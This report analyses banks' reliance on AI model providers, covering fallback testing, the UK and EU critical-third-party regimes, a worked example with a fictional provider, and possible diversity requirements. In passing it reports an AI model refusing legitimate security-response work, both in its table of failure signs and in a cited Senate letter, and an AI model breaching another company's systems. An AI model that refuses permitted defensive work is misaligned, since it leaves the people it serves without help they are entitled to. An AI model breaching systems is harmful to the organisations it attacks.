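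One version of this test should leave the main model connected but give the desk some wrong answers, the kind of fault that affected Amazon's support site in 2025.

A timed manual exercise is cheaper. A shift could sort 500 old alerts using only logs and the written procedure, while a colleague times them and marks the results. At five minutes an alert, seven people would need about six hours, so the exercise would show that they could not meet a one-hour limit without rules to shorten the list. Holding it at night, with the usual chat system switched off, would be a fairer test of the staff most likely to be on their own.

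Neither exercise can show what happens when every bank switches at once. Suppose 40 banks name the same provider as their backup, and it has enough spare capacity for ten. Each bank could test its fallback on a different day and pass, but 30 of the fallbacks would fail in an emergency that made all the banks switch together.

A sector-wide exercise could find this problem, but sending 40 banks' full traffic to Birch might cause the outage everyone was preparing for. The authorities could first ask each bank for its chosen fallback and expected peak demand, add up the demand for Birch and ask Birch how much it could serve. A live trial could then send Birch a small fraction of the traffic for a few minutes, mainly to test accounts, connections and usage limits.

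The Bank of England's current exercise is the closest any financial authority has come in 2026 to testing the loss of an AI provider. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a test, launched in April, of how large firms would cope with disruption at a cloud company and other suppliers. Firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. The scenario matches that of SIMEX26, this year's market-wide simulation. The previous simulation, described in the Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024), rehearsed a failure of major infrastructure that required a total shutdown. A cloud failure could also take down AI services, so some desks may have discovered a dependence they had missed. But CORST is not designed around the loss of an AI provider, which could happen while every cloud is working.

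The Bank's other work on AI in 2026 addresses different dangers. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes simulations of whether AI trading agents would all buy or sell together. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that in October officials were still considering a stress test of AI's effects. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that in November the Bank said it would add threats from frontier AI to its 2027 operational test and prepare an exercise in which authorities coordinate their response to several simultaneous cyber incidents. In that plan, AI makes the attacks worse. The Bank could make the 2027 test more demanding by also taking away the models that defenders would use to respond, ideally halfway through.

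### Common failures and their warning signs

Most of the ways a fallback fails leave some trace beforehand, if someone is looking for it.

| How the fallback fails | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| It shares a data centre, cloud or sign-in service with the main model | The two slow down or fail within minutes of each other, or the same owner appears twice on the dependency map |
| Its account has lapsed or its usage limit is too low | Test requests at peak volume return sign-in or limit errors |
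| It refuses legitimate security work | Refusals rise when staff replay old alerts containing malicious code |
| The switch never happens because the main model gives wrong answers instead of errors | Scores on the fixed set of old alerts fall while error counts stay normal |
| Repeated requests overload it | The number of requests climbs while the number of new alerts stays flat |
| It repeats work that the main model had finished | The same action appears twice in the log with different request numbers |
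| It has fallen behind the attackers | It scores well on old attacks and badly on recent ones |
| An intruder can reach it | An administrator's password for the bank's ordinary systems also works on the fallback |
| Staff have lost the skill to work without a model | Each timed exercise takes longer than the last, or people ask where to find the procedure |

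## Deciding which providers regulators should supervise directly

A bank can ask its AI provider which data centres it uses and how it tests them, but usually cannot compel an answer. A regulator can, if the law gives it authority over the supplier as well as the bank. The UK, the EU and the United States all have such laws, though legislators wrote them with other kinds of supplier in mind.

### How the UK regime works

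Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party if it thinks a failure of the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the economy or the financial system, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. Parliament set no numerical threshold. The Treasury does not have to show that a failure is likely, and a threat to public confidence is enough even if every bank would stay solvent.

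Three regulators normally propose the candidates: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the FCA. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

1. The regulators recommend a company, although the Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. The Treasury writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond.
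3. The Treasury weighs the evidence and decides, generally within another three months.
4. If it goes ahead, it tells the company which of its services count as material and makes regulations naming the company. Parliament does not debate them.

Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* lists six fundamental rules for designated companies. A designated company must act with integrity, use skill and care, be prudent, manage its risks effectively, organise its affairs responsibly, and be open with the regulators. The first five rules apply mainly to *systemic services*, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The duty to be open covers everything the company sells.

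More detailed rules require the company to map the people, technology and suppliers behind each of its systemic services and to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption, much as a bank sets an impact tolerance. It must then test whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its incident plan with some of the firms it serves. After a serious incident, it must report in stages to the regulators and the affected firms, ending with an account of the cause. It must also have plans to help firms leave and recover their data.

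The regulators can demand information, inspect the company and direct it to act. If it breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict or forbid its sales to financial firms. Angus McFadyen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, describes this as "oversight, not supervision", because the regulators do not supervise the whole company as they would a bank.

The regime took effect in January 2025 but applied to no companies until 13 July 2026, when the first designations came into force. The FCA records these as Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. These five supply products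 such as investment software, market data and payment systems. Their designation shows that the regulators are willing to include companies outside cloud computing, so an AI provider's absence from the list isn't due to a narrow interpretation of the law.

### How the EU regime works

The EU law DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and lets three European authorities designate critical suppliers. These authorities cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets (ESMA). According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three authorities collected data from the registers, worked with national regulators to assess each supplier, and gave those they considered critical a chance to object.

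The assessment has four criteria, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* summarises:

- how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do to the financial system
- how important the supplier's customers are
- how heavily each part of the financial sector relies on it
- how easily its customers could replace it

Detailed rules adopted in 2024 begin with a numerical screen, mainly for suppliers that support critical or important functions at 10% or more of one type of financial firm, measured both by number of firms and by assets.

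Each designated company gets a *lead overseer*, the authority whose sector accounts for most of the assets held by the company's financial customers. The lead overseer can demand documents, inspect the company and recommend changes. A company that rejects a recommendation must explain why. The lead overseer can publicise the refusal, and national regulators can eventually require financial firms to stop using the service.

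The lead overseer can also fine a company that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on what it has done. The fine is up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for at most six months, so the total is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover. A company that cooperates with inspectors but rejects their advice does not face these fines.

On 18 November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 companies. *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (Muvija M and Young, 2026) mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services. The list also includes Bloomberg, the software company SAP and the data-centre company Equinix. Cloudflare, which had a worldwide outage the same day, was not on the list.

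### How US powers differ

American regulators do not designate technology suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a federal banking regulator can examine certain work that a bank outsources as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or the work starting, whichever comes first.

Congress designed the Act for companies that sorted cheques and posted interest, but the Act also covers other bookkeeping, statistical and similar work. Regulators have long applied it to data processing and online banking, and in 2019 Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia. Regulators could probably apply the Act to an AI model that sorts a bank's security alerts, though a provider might argue that analysing an intrusion is not the kind of clerical work Congress described.

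The Act lets the Federal Reserve and the two other main banking regulators examine banks' suppliers, but they concentrate on those they consider most significant and do not publish a list. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether examiners have ever visited OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act covers only work for banks, so it gives no authority over the same model when an insurer or a stockbroker uses it.

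| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a supplier comes under the regime | The Treasury designates it, usually on the regulators' recommendation | Three European authorities designate it, using firms' registers | It does certain kinds of work for a bank |
| Main test | Failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | Systemic impact, importance of customers, reliance and substitutability | The type of work |
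| Main tools | Binding rules, scenario tests, incident reports, inspections | Inspections and recommendations | Examinations |
| Strongest measures | Public censure, limits or a ban on serving financial firms | Daily fines for obstruction; firms may have to stop using the supplier | Formal orders or agreements to fix weaknesses |
| Companies named | 9 by November 2026 | 19 in November 2025 | No public list |
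| Named companies that mainly sell AI models | None | None | Not known |

### AI models on designated clouds

None of the nine providers designated in the UK or the 19 named in the EU mainly sells AI models. The European authorities update their list every year, so that could change. Google and Microsoft develop models, but they are on both lists because of the cloud services they sell to financial firms.

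Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell other companies' models through their clouds. Whether the UK regulators oversee those models depends on whether they count the model service as systemic, and the public lists name only companies. How a bank buys its model also makes a difference:

- If a bank buys Claude through Amazon, its supplier is a designated company. Amazon has to be open with the regulators about the model service in any case, but the rules on testing and incident reports apply only if that service is systemic. If it is, Amazon also has to manage the risk that Anthropic fails.
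- If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, the regulators can examine the Amazon servers underneath but not Anthropic's sign-in system, safety filters or model updates.
- If Anthropic answers the bank's request from the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, no designated company need be involved at all, because SpaceX is on neither list.

Supervising cloud providers therefore helps with failures like the empty address record at Amazon, but it would not have helped with Anthropic's March 2026 outage if, as the company indicated, unexpected demand for Claude itself caused it.

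The EU regime has much the same gap. Morgan Lewis suggests that the European authorities may reach important undesignated companies by examining how designated ones manage their subcontractors. The authorities could learn about a model's developer this way when a designated cloud provider resells the model, but not when a bank buys from the developer directly, because the cloud provider is then the subcontractor and the developer is the company outside the regime.

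### Testing a fictional provider

Birch is the fictional AI provider behind the bank's security software. Suppose the UK and the EU each have 100 banks, and 30 in each use Birch to sort security alerts. In each place, those 30 include three of the five largest banks and hold 35% of all bank assets.

In the EU, the result depends first on what the banks record in their registers. Six of the 30 buy from Birch directly and class the work as critical. The other 24 use Birch through another vendor's security software. Only two of those class the software as supporting a critical function, so the other 22 do not have to list the companies behind it. The authorities would therefore see only eight banks relying on Birch for critical work. If those eight hold 9% of bank assets, Birch falls short of the 10% screen on both measures, although its actual figures are 30% and 35%.

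If the banks corrected their registers, Birch would pass the screen and the authorities would move on to the wider assessment. The size of its customers would count in favour of designation. Substitutability would be harder to judge, because only the banks that have already tested another model on their own alerts could replace Birch easily.

In the UK, the Treasury could take all 30 banks into account regardless of how they had filled in their forms, as long as someone had told it about them. The number and type of customers would clearly count in favour of designation. It would be harder to judge how much alert sorting matters to something essential, such as payments.

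Suppose that all three large banks could sort alerts for three days with fixed rules and trained staff. An outage at Birch would then be expensive and unpleasant but would hardly threaten financial stability. Now suppose that none of them could, and that they would shut down payments because they could not tell which systems an intruder had reached. If they handle 40% of the country's payments between them, the outage could very plausibly damage confidence. Birch would meet the test only in the second case, even though its customers and product are the same in both.

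Regulators cannot decide whether to supervise an AI provider directly without knowing what fallbacks its customers have. Market share alone is a poor guide, because most surveys count a bank whose staff draft emails with ChatGPT the same as one that relies on it to contain an attack.

The regulators should have better information from 18 March 2027, when UK firms must start reporting their material suppliers. The law firm HSF Kramer expects these reports to help the regulators identify new candidates for designation. If the regulators waited for the reports and the Treasury then took its usual six months, it could not designate an AI provider before September 2027. The reports will have the same weakness as the EU registers if banks overlook models built into other software.

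### The case for designating AI providers

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, made the most prominent call for designation. Its *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The MPs said they could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use powers it had held for more than a year.

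The FCA had already argued that the law was broad enough, saying the regime could cover "the systemic use of a common AI model", including biased data and how well the model copes with unusual conditions, according to Pinsent Masons' *FCA: AI providers could face UK financial services regulation*. This matters because many banks could suffer from the same wrong answers while the provider's service was running perfectly, and a regulator that looked only at downtime would miss the problem.

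The best practical argument for direct supervision is that it would give banks information they have little power to get alone. Most UK firms lack deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, and AI providers rarely publish the cause of an outage. A designated provider would have to map its own suppliers, test its systemic services and share some of the results with the banks that use them. Pinsent Masons partner Luke Scanlon expects much of the attention in the regime's first months to go to the duty to give information directly to financial firms.

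There is also a case for designating AI providers early. The independent Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA, predicts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030, HSF Kramer reports. Designation takes about six months, and a company then needs time to map and test its services. If regulators wait until banks plainly depend on an AI provider in emergencies, the banks may go a year or more without the protection these steps provide.

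The Treasury Committee asked the largest suppliers of AI to UK finance for their views. Radmore reports in *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* that the biggest expected to be designated and supported the regime, though they warned against duplicating existing rules. Some smaller companies, and some that do not focus on finance, did not expect to be designated. The biggest suppliers' support is only modest evidence for the regime, since they can most easily afford to comply.

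### The government's response

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Treasury also disputed that the existing framework was ineffective (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). It was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designation decisions during 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026), but did not promise that any of them would concern AI.

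The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Treasury could designate an AI provider whose failure would threaten financial stability. But Breeden said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, and added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

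By early December the Treasury had carried out the committee's recommendation for cloud providers but not for AI providers. HSF Kramer reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July designations and said ministers might eventually have to consider adding particular AI companies. Her comment was noticeably milder than the January recommendation, which had given the Treasury a deadline.

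The minister responsible, Rachel Blake, told the committee in July that the government intended to designate only a small number of suppliers. So a list of nine could still grow, but it probably won't include every AI company that banks use.

### The case against

Breeden's point about early use is the most serious objection. If banks can manage without a model, putting its provider under special rules costs money and gains little. The regulators' 2026 survey partly supports this, since very few firms had given AI agents broad autonomy. However, Breeden was writing on 1 April, and later that month Anthropic unveiled Mythos and large American banks confirmed that they were testing it. The assessment also relies on firms' knowledge of their own dependence, which the same survey suggests is limited.

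Sending requests to a different AI model is easier than moving a bank's whole payment system to another cloud, but most of the executives in IBM's survey who had tried to change AI vendors found it difficult. Individual banks can also overestimate how easily they could all replace a provider at once, because many may be counting on the same backup's spare capacity.

Designation might also look like an official guarantee. A bank could assume that the regulators had checked Anthropic's models and reduce its own testing, although the Treasury says designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service. The UK rules also forbid a designated company from suggesting that the regulators endorse it. Morgan Lewis identifies a subtler problem in the EU, where suppliers may argue in contract negotiations that banks need fewer audit rights because a public authority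 already inspects the suppliers, and a bank that accepted this would know less about its provider than before.

The last objection is that the main AI providers are American. An IT worker in UK finance told Computer Weekly (*Tech giants come under watch of UK finance regulators*, 2026) that British finance was only "a tiny slice of a tiny slice" of what the big suppliers do, and doubted that regulators could ever ban one, because the banks would have nowhere else to go. The same objection applies to cloud providers, and it has not stopped the Treasury from designating them. A ban is also a last resort. Most of the regime's benefit would come from tests and reports, which big suppliers have said they will cooperate with.

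Regulators gain a little more influence by cooperating. In January 2026 the UK regulators signed an agreement with the European authorities to coordinate their oversight of critical suppliers and share information. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are now on both the UK and European lists. If both sides asked an AI provider for the same scenario test, the provider would find it harder to dismiss the request and would have less reason to complain about duplication.

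American policy could still prevent a UK regulator from testing an AI provider's newest model, even if the regulator can inspect the provider's procedures. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's unpublished framework for advanced models as a de facto licensing system, and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What designation could have changed in June

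If Anthropic had been a critical third party in June 2026, the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would still have happened. The UK regulators can direct a company to keep a service running, but neither they nor EU officials can release it from an American export control.

Designation would have come too late anyway. The first UK designations took effect a month after the order. Even if the regulators had recommended Anthropic on the day it unveiled Mythos in April, the usual process would have lasted until October. Fable 5 was also too new for a regulator to have asked for a test.

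Designation could have helped with preparation. A regulator might have asked Anthropic to rehearse the sudden withdrawal of a model, and Anthropic would probably have discovered that it could not check customers' nationality in real time. Fixing that would have let American customers keep access, but British banks would still have lost it if the order barred them. Those banks needed advance warning that they could lose access, and a tested alternative. Anthropic could have helped them check beforehand how well Opus 4.8 did the same work.

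The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, August 2026) warns that allies may doubt whether American systems will be available when they need them. It also reports that after an OpenAI model breached another company's systems, that company had to turn to a Chinese model because an American one refused too much of the response work. The American model was running, so uptime figures would not have revealed the problem. A scenario test with realistic security requests could have revealed it, and a regulator could require such a test if the provider were designated.

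### What designation could have changed in September

Designation might have revealed the cause of the triple outage of 3 September, though it would not have prevented it. Three months later, customers still do not know whether Claude and Grok failed from the same fault. If Anthropic had been designated and the incident had been serious enough, it would have had to report the cause to the regulators and the affected banks. Designating Anthropic alone might have been enough, since its report should have shown whether its failure began in Memphis.

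But the outage might not have been serious enough, because the UK duty applies to incidents that seriously disrupt a systemic service, and Claude's errors lasted less than three hours. The United States has a clearer threshold. Under a 2021 rule, companies that do covered work for banks have to notify them as soon as possible of incidents likely to disrupt a service materially for four hours or more. Grok's outage was the longest of the three at about 3 hours 35 minutes, so none of them reached four hours. OpenAI's failure on 23 July lasted 6 hours 42 minutes, which was long enough to count if its work for a bank falls under the 1962 Act.

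Two designated companies have had significant outages since July. Microsoft's network gateways failed on 30 September, and Google's London region lost power to one of its zones on 20 October. These outages are weak evidence against the regime, because designated companies have a year to complete much of the required mapping and testing. Google's failure is a good case for the regulators to pursue, since some customers could not fail over because there was too little spare capacity. Only Google and the regulators can find out whether London now has enough spare capacity for everyone who plans to use it.

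## Choosing fallback and diversity requirements

Even if regulators supervised every large AI provider directly, banks would still have to prepare for losing one. Existing laws require this, though lawmakers wrote them for technology suppliers in general.

### What buyers must already do

The main rules on suppliers in the EU, the UK and Australia require a bank to plan for losing its AI provider, but not to have a second one.

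Before a firm signs a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function, the European Union's DORA requires it to assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one for other such work. The firm must also "weigh the benefits and costs of alternative solutions", such as using different suppliers. After signing, it must "identify alternative solutions and develop transition plans" for moving the work elsewhere or back in-house, test its exit plan, and keep contingency measures for a sudden failure. DORA mentions a strategy of using several vendors, but only "where applicable".

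A bank could comply with the duty to weigh alternatives by carefully comparing two AI providers, choosing one and recording why. It could also miss a dependency that the two share, because the article on concentration does not define "closely connected", and a bank might reasonably treat providers that rent the same data centre as unconnected.

In the UK, the PRA's *SS2/21* sets out what the regulator expects of banks and insurers that rely on outside suppliers. It distinguishes a business continuity plan, which keeps a service running through a disruption, from a plan for a *stressed exit*, which means leaving a supplier as a last resort, for example because it has become insolvent. The PRA "does not prescribe or have a preferred form of exit" as long as important business services continue. Firms can use a back-up vendor or choose other options, though the PRA may expect more of a large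 bank that moves its core systems to the cloud. When the US government ordered Mythos 5 withdrawn in June 2026, a bank could not have known which plan it needed, because nobody had said when the order would end.

Australia comes closest to requiring a fallback for AI. The *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), from the country's prudential regulator, APRA, reproduces the binding standard, CPS 230, and adds advice. Under the standard, a firm must assess concentration risk before signing an important contract, test scenarios in which suppliers fail, and be able to leave the contract in an orderly way. An April letter about AI (APRA, 2026) says that where AI supports critical operations, "credible fallback processes are required". Trained people with a written procedure could presumably count as a fallback.

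The same letter suggests that firms often fall short of such rules. APRA examined large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. Few showed robust contingency planning or had tested how they would replace a critical AI provider, and some relied heavily on one provider for several uses. APRA gave no numbers, but these were some of the largest firms it regulates, so smaller ones are unlikely to be better prepared. APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage".

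### Why banks buy too little protection

A bank pays the full cost of its fallback but gets only part of the benefit. The rest goes to people and firms outside the bank, including customers waiting for their wages and other banks waiting for payments. Economists call this an *externality*, an effect of a decision on those who had no part in it.

Based on the earlier figures, a server running an open-weight model would cost the fictional medium-sized bank $237,000 a year more than a second provider. It would prevent a three-day gap in 0.4% of years. If such a gap would cost the bank $30 million, the server would save it an average of $120,000 a year, which is less than its extra cost, so the bank has no financial reason to buy one.

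The calculation changes if 20 such banks depend on the same two AI providers. Assume that the harm to everyone else, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of banks that stop. One stopped bank costs others only $1 million, because its customers can manage with other banks for a few days. If all 20 stop, others lose $400 million (20²). A server at one bank would reduce that to $361 million (19²), saving others $39 million on top of the $30 million it saves the bank. The average benefit is then $276,000 a year, more than the server costs.

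Each extra server helps other people less, because fewer banks are left to fail together. On these figures, servers are worth buying for five of the 20 banks, but not for a sixth. A rule that made all 20 buy one would therefore waste money, even though banks left to themselves would buy none. The assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of stopped banks may not be exact, but harm probably grows faster than the number itself, since fewer working banks are left to help the stopped banks' customers.

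Banks also have less to fear from losing their AI tools if many other banks lose theirs at the same time, because they can all blame the provider instead of each having to explain itself. They may also expect the government to help. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned in an earlier ECB study, *The rise of artificial intelligence*, that concentrated AI suppliers could worsen "too-big-to-fail" problems, in which companies expect a rescue because their failure would hurt so many others.

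Competition, by contrast, gives banks a reason to have a fallback. A bank that stays open while its rivals are closed may win some of their customers, and this reward is largest when few banks have a fallback. But customers can't compare banks' fallbacks in advance, so the reward comes only after a failure that may never happen.

### What official bodies and industry have proposed

The most far-reaching ideas come from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee. In December 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues argued that existing financial rules, suitably adjusted, would probably be enough to keep the financial system resilient. But they thought that concentration among AI providers and the similarity of their models might require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". They suggested, among other things, a "skin-in-the-game" requirement that would make AI providers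 bear some of the risk, much as a deposit makes a home buyer share the risk of a mortgage.

If providers had to pay for downtime, they would have more reason to keep spare machines. But having to compensate every bank for a withdrawn model might lead a provider to leave a dangerous one running. A compensation rule would need an exception for safety withdrawals, and providers might then describe ordinary outages as safety measures. Cecchetti and colleagues say that the law would first have to be very clear about who is responsible when AI causes harm. They also warn that insurers selling protection against AI risks could themselves concentrate those risks.

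The European Central Bank's proposals are more modest. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026) examines how banks and asset managers use AI. It found that shared technology can expose firms to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). It recommends collecting better data on how firms use AI, overseeing critical providers more closely, and updating market safeguards and supervisors' capabilities. These measures would help supervisors notice concentration earlier, but would not give any bank an alternative supplier.

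The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has focused on how firms manage AI. In June it consulted on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026), and in October it published its report on them (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). The practices are guidance, so they bind a bank only if its national regulator turns them into rules.

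The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, was more specific about shared failures in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), published between the consultation and the final report. He asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial system*. To prepare for that, a bank has to rehearse more than its own failure.

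techUK, a British trade association for technology companies, published a paper on supplier choice in November 2026. It favours more consistent procurement and assurance, along with contract terms that cover the possible withdrawal of an AI model, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). techUK's members sell technology, so they gain if banks buy from more suppliers and repeat fewer checks on each one. The contract terms would be useful to banks anyway. Banks should be more careful about accepting fewer checks, since many already know too little about the AI they buy.

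### Eight possible requirements

| Requirement | What it helps with | Who pays first | New risk | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback | Any failure the fallback does not share | Each bank | Banks rehearse only easy failures | Unannounced exercise |
| Second AI provider | Outage or recall at one company | Each bank | More ways in for attackers, and a crowded backup | Cut off the main provider in a test |
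| Limit on concentration | One failure stopping most banks | Banks that have to move | Banks have to use worse models | Compare banks' registers with providers' customer lists |
| Portability standard | Slow switching | AI providers and software vendors | A flaw in the standard affects everyone | Time the move of a sample task |
| Disclosure of compute suppliers | Hidden common causes | AI providers | The list helps saboteurs | Compare it with data-centre owners' records |
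| Reserved capacity for responders | Overload | Responders or taxpayers | Other customers wait, or too many people qualify | Test registered accounts at peak load |
| Public reserve of models and machines | Outages and foreign orders | Taxpayers | Everyone relies on the same reserve | Timed start-up |
| Notice before a government withdraws a model | Sudden loss of access | People whom the model may harm in the meantime | Attackers get the same warning | Independent review of each order |

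### Tested fallbacks

Requiring a tested fallback would be the smallest change. Existing rules already require most of what it involves, but they lack a common test for AI. A regulator could set a test scenario in which the main AI provider is unavailable for 72 hours during a cyberattack while every cloud keeps working. In Australia, APRA can already require a whole class of firms to include a scenario of its choosing in their exercises.

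Banks could meet this requirement with another model, simpler software or people, so a small bank would not have to buy a model it didn't need. But a fallback exercise is easy to pass if the bank chooses the date and the task. An inspector would learn more by arriving unannounced, choosing which provider to treat as failed and watching staff sort old alerts without it.

APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) similarly includes dependency maps and tested fallbacks in its list of evidence for shared dependencies. The two Australian regulators held nine meetings with more than 380 organisations, including banks and their suppliers. The paper also recommends that boards decide in advance who can shut systems down.

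### A compulsory second provider

A second AI provider helps if the main one has an outage or recalls its model. It is less useful against wrong answers, because frontier models from different companies tend to make many of the same mistakes. It would not help if a government order covered both providers.

A rule that requires banks to have a second model should let them keep it on standby rather than make them use it every day, because it may be worse than the main one. If the main model gets 10% of difficult alerts wrong and the second gets 20% wrong, splitting the alerts evenly raises the error rate from 10% to 15%. Using the second model only when the main one is down, say 0.5% of the time, raises it to 10.05%.

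A second supplier also gives attackers another way in. If each provider has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes the bank's data, using two roughly doubles the risk. In return, the bank's time without any model would fall from 44 hours a year to under five, assuming as before that a tenth of downtime has a cause common to both providers. The bank can reduce the extra risk by removing personal details from the old alerts it uses for testing, and by giving the backup access to live systems only when it takes over.

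If such a rule took effect, many banks might also choose the same backup. A regulator could publish how many banks rely on each provider as a backup and how much capacity that provider has for them. Banks would then have a selfish reason to avoid a crowded backup. If the regulator assigned backups instead, the load would be spread more evenly, but banks could blame the regulator for a bad choice.

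### Limits on concentration

International banking rules generally cap a bank's exposure to a single borrower at 25% of its core capital. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that these large-exposure rules may need adjusting because of AI. Their suggestion concerns financial exposures, but a regulator might be tempted to limit dependence on AI providers in the same way.

Within one bank, such a limit could make the response to a cyberattack less reliable. A bank that splits its lending equally between two borrowers loses only half if one defaults. But if it uses one AI provider to sort alerts and another to investigate intruders, and needs both to contain an attack, an outage at either stops the response. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, the bank can't respond about 1% of the time, twice as often as with one provider doing both jobs.

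A limit for the whole sector avoids this problem. If each provider could handle critical work for at most 40% of banks, one provider's outage could stop that work at no more than 40% of them, though the failure of a data centre shared by two providers could still affect more. But once a provider reached the limit, the banks using it might be those that signed first rather than those that needed it most. A limit could also have denied some banks access to Mythos in April 2026, when no other model was as good.

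Charging banks for risky dependence would be more flexible. APRA's *Practice guide* explains that the Australian regulator can make a firm that manages operational risk badly hold additional capital. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest similar capital requirements for European banks that use AI imprudently. If a bank could avoid the charge by building an independent fallback, the banks that could build one most cheaply would probably do so first. That would suit the example where only five of the 20 banks should have a server. The additional capital would absorb losses but would not sort alerts, so the charge would have to be large enough to change what banks do.

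### Portability and disclosure

A portability standard would let a bank move its instructions, records and connections to other software from one model to another without rebuilding them. Parts of such a standard already exist. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which OpenAI and Google also support, gives models a common way to connect to other software. The PRA expects firms to consider industry standards and switching tools when they plan an exit.

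Such a standard would speed up the technical work, but the bank would still have to test how the new model ranks its alerts. Contracts can also help. *APRA's AI letter* (2026), a guide by the law firm MinterEllison, recommends terms covering notice of model updates, inspection rights and moving to another supplier. Small banks have little power to negotiate such terms, so they would gain most if regulators or trade bodies agreed a standard contract with AI providers.

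Disclosing compute suppliers would let banks find out whether a fallback is independent. They often cannot do so now because DORA's rules on contracts, like its register, require no location detail beyond the country or region. Disclosure would not prevent any failure by itself.

Publishing a full list of buildings would help saboteurs, which is a serious objection after the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. AI providers could instead give regulators a confidential list and update it whenever they moved work. The regulator would tell a bank only whether its main provider and its backup shared a site. This would be a cheap way to start collecting the better data the ECB study calls for.

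### Priority for responders

Governments have long had to decide whose calls should get through when telephone networks are congested. In the United States, officials and essential workers can register for the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service, which gives their calls priority.

A British scheme for restricting mobile networks to registered phones went badly after the London bombings of 7 July 2005. The City of London Police had one network apply it around Aldgate station for several hours, and large numbers of ordinary calls failed. The group coordinating the wider response had decided against using it, partly because it was not sure the right people were carrying registered phones. An AI provider would have the same problem if it tried to identify responders among its users during an attack.

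Security teams that had registered beforehand might need very little of a large provider's capacity. If 40 banks each sorted 20,000 alerts a day, at 11,000 tokens per alert, they would use 8.8 billion tokens a day in total. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was handling about 6 billion tokens a minute, so the banks' daily use would equal about a minute and a half of that traffic. Investigating intruders with AI agents would use more, but probably still a small share of the provider's capacity.

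Giving a list of organisations priority in an emergency would cost much less than reserving machines that sit idle until one occurs. This works only if the list stays short, and many organisations would have reasons to call their work urgent. Priority also doesn't help if the model is faulty or banned.

### A public reserve

A government could keep open-weight models ready on its own machines for responders who lose their AI provider. If 100 banks each ran a server at $250,000 a year, they would spend $25 million in total. A shared reserve of 20 servers would cost $5 million, or $50,000 per bank, and would be enough as long as no more than 20 banks needed it at once.

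In an emergency that affected all 100 banks, 80 would get nothing. A reserve therefore makes most sense for hospitals, local emergency services and small banks that could not run a model themselves. Large banks should not count on it. The reserve would also need at least two sites, because one fire could otherwise disable everyone's fallback.

A foreign government could not switch off models already on these machines, but these models would be some months behind the best closed ones. AI providers could narrow the gap by placing copies of their closed models in *escrow*, where a neutral party holds them and releases them in agreed circumstances. The PRA mentions escrow among the temporary measures that firms might use after losing a supplier. Providers would probably resist because the stored copies would attract thieves. An American order could also forbid the release of an American model.

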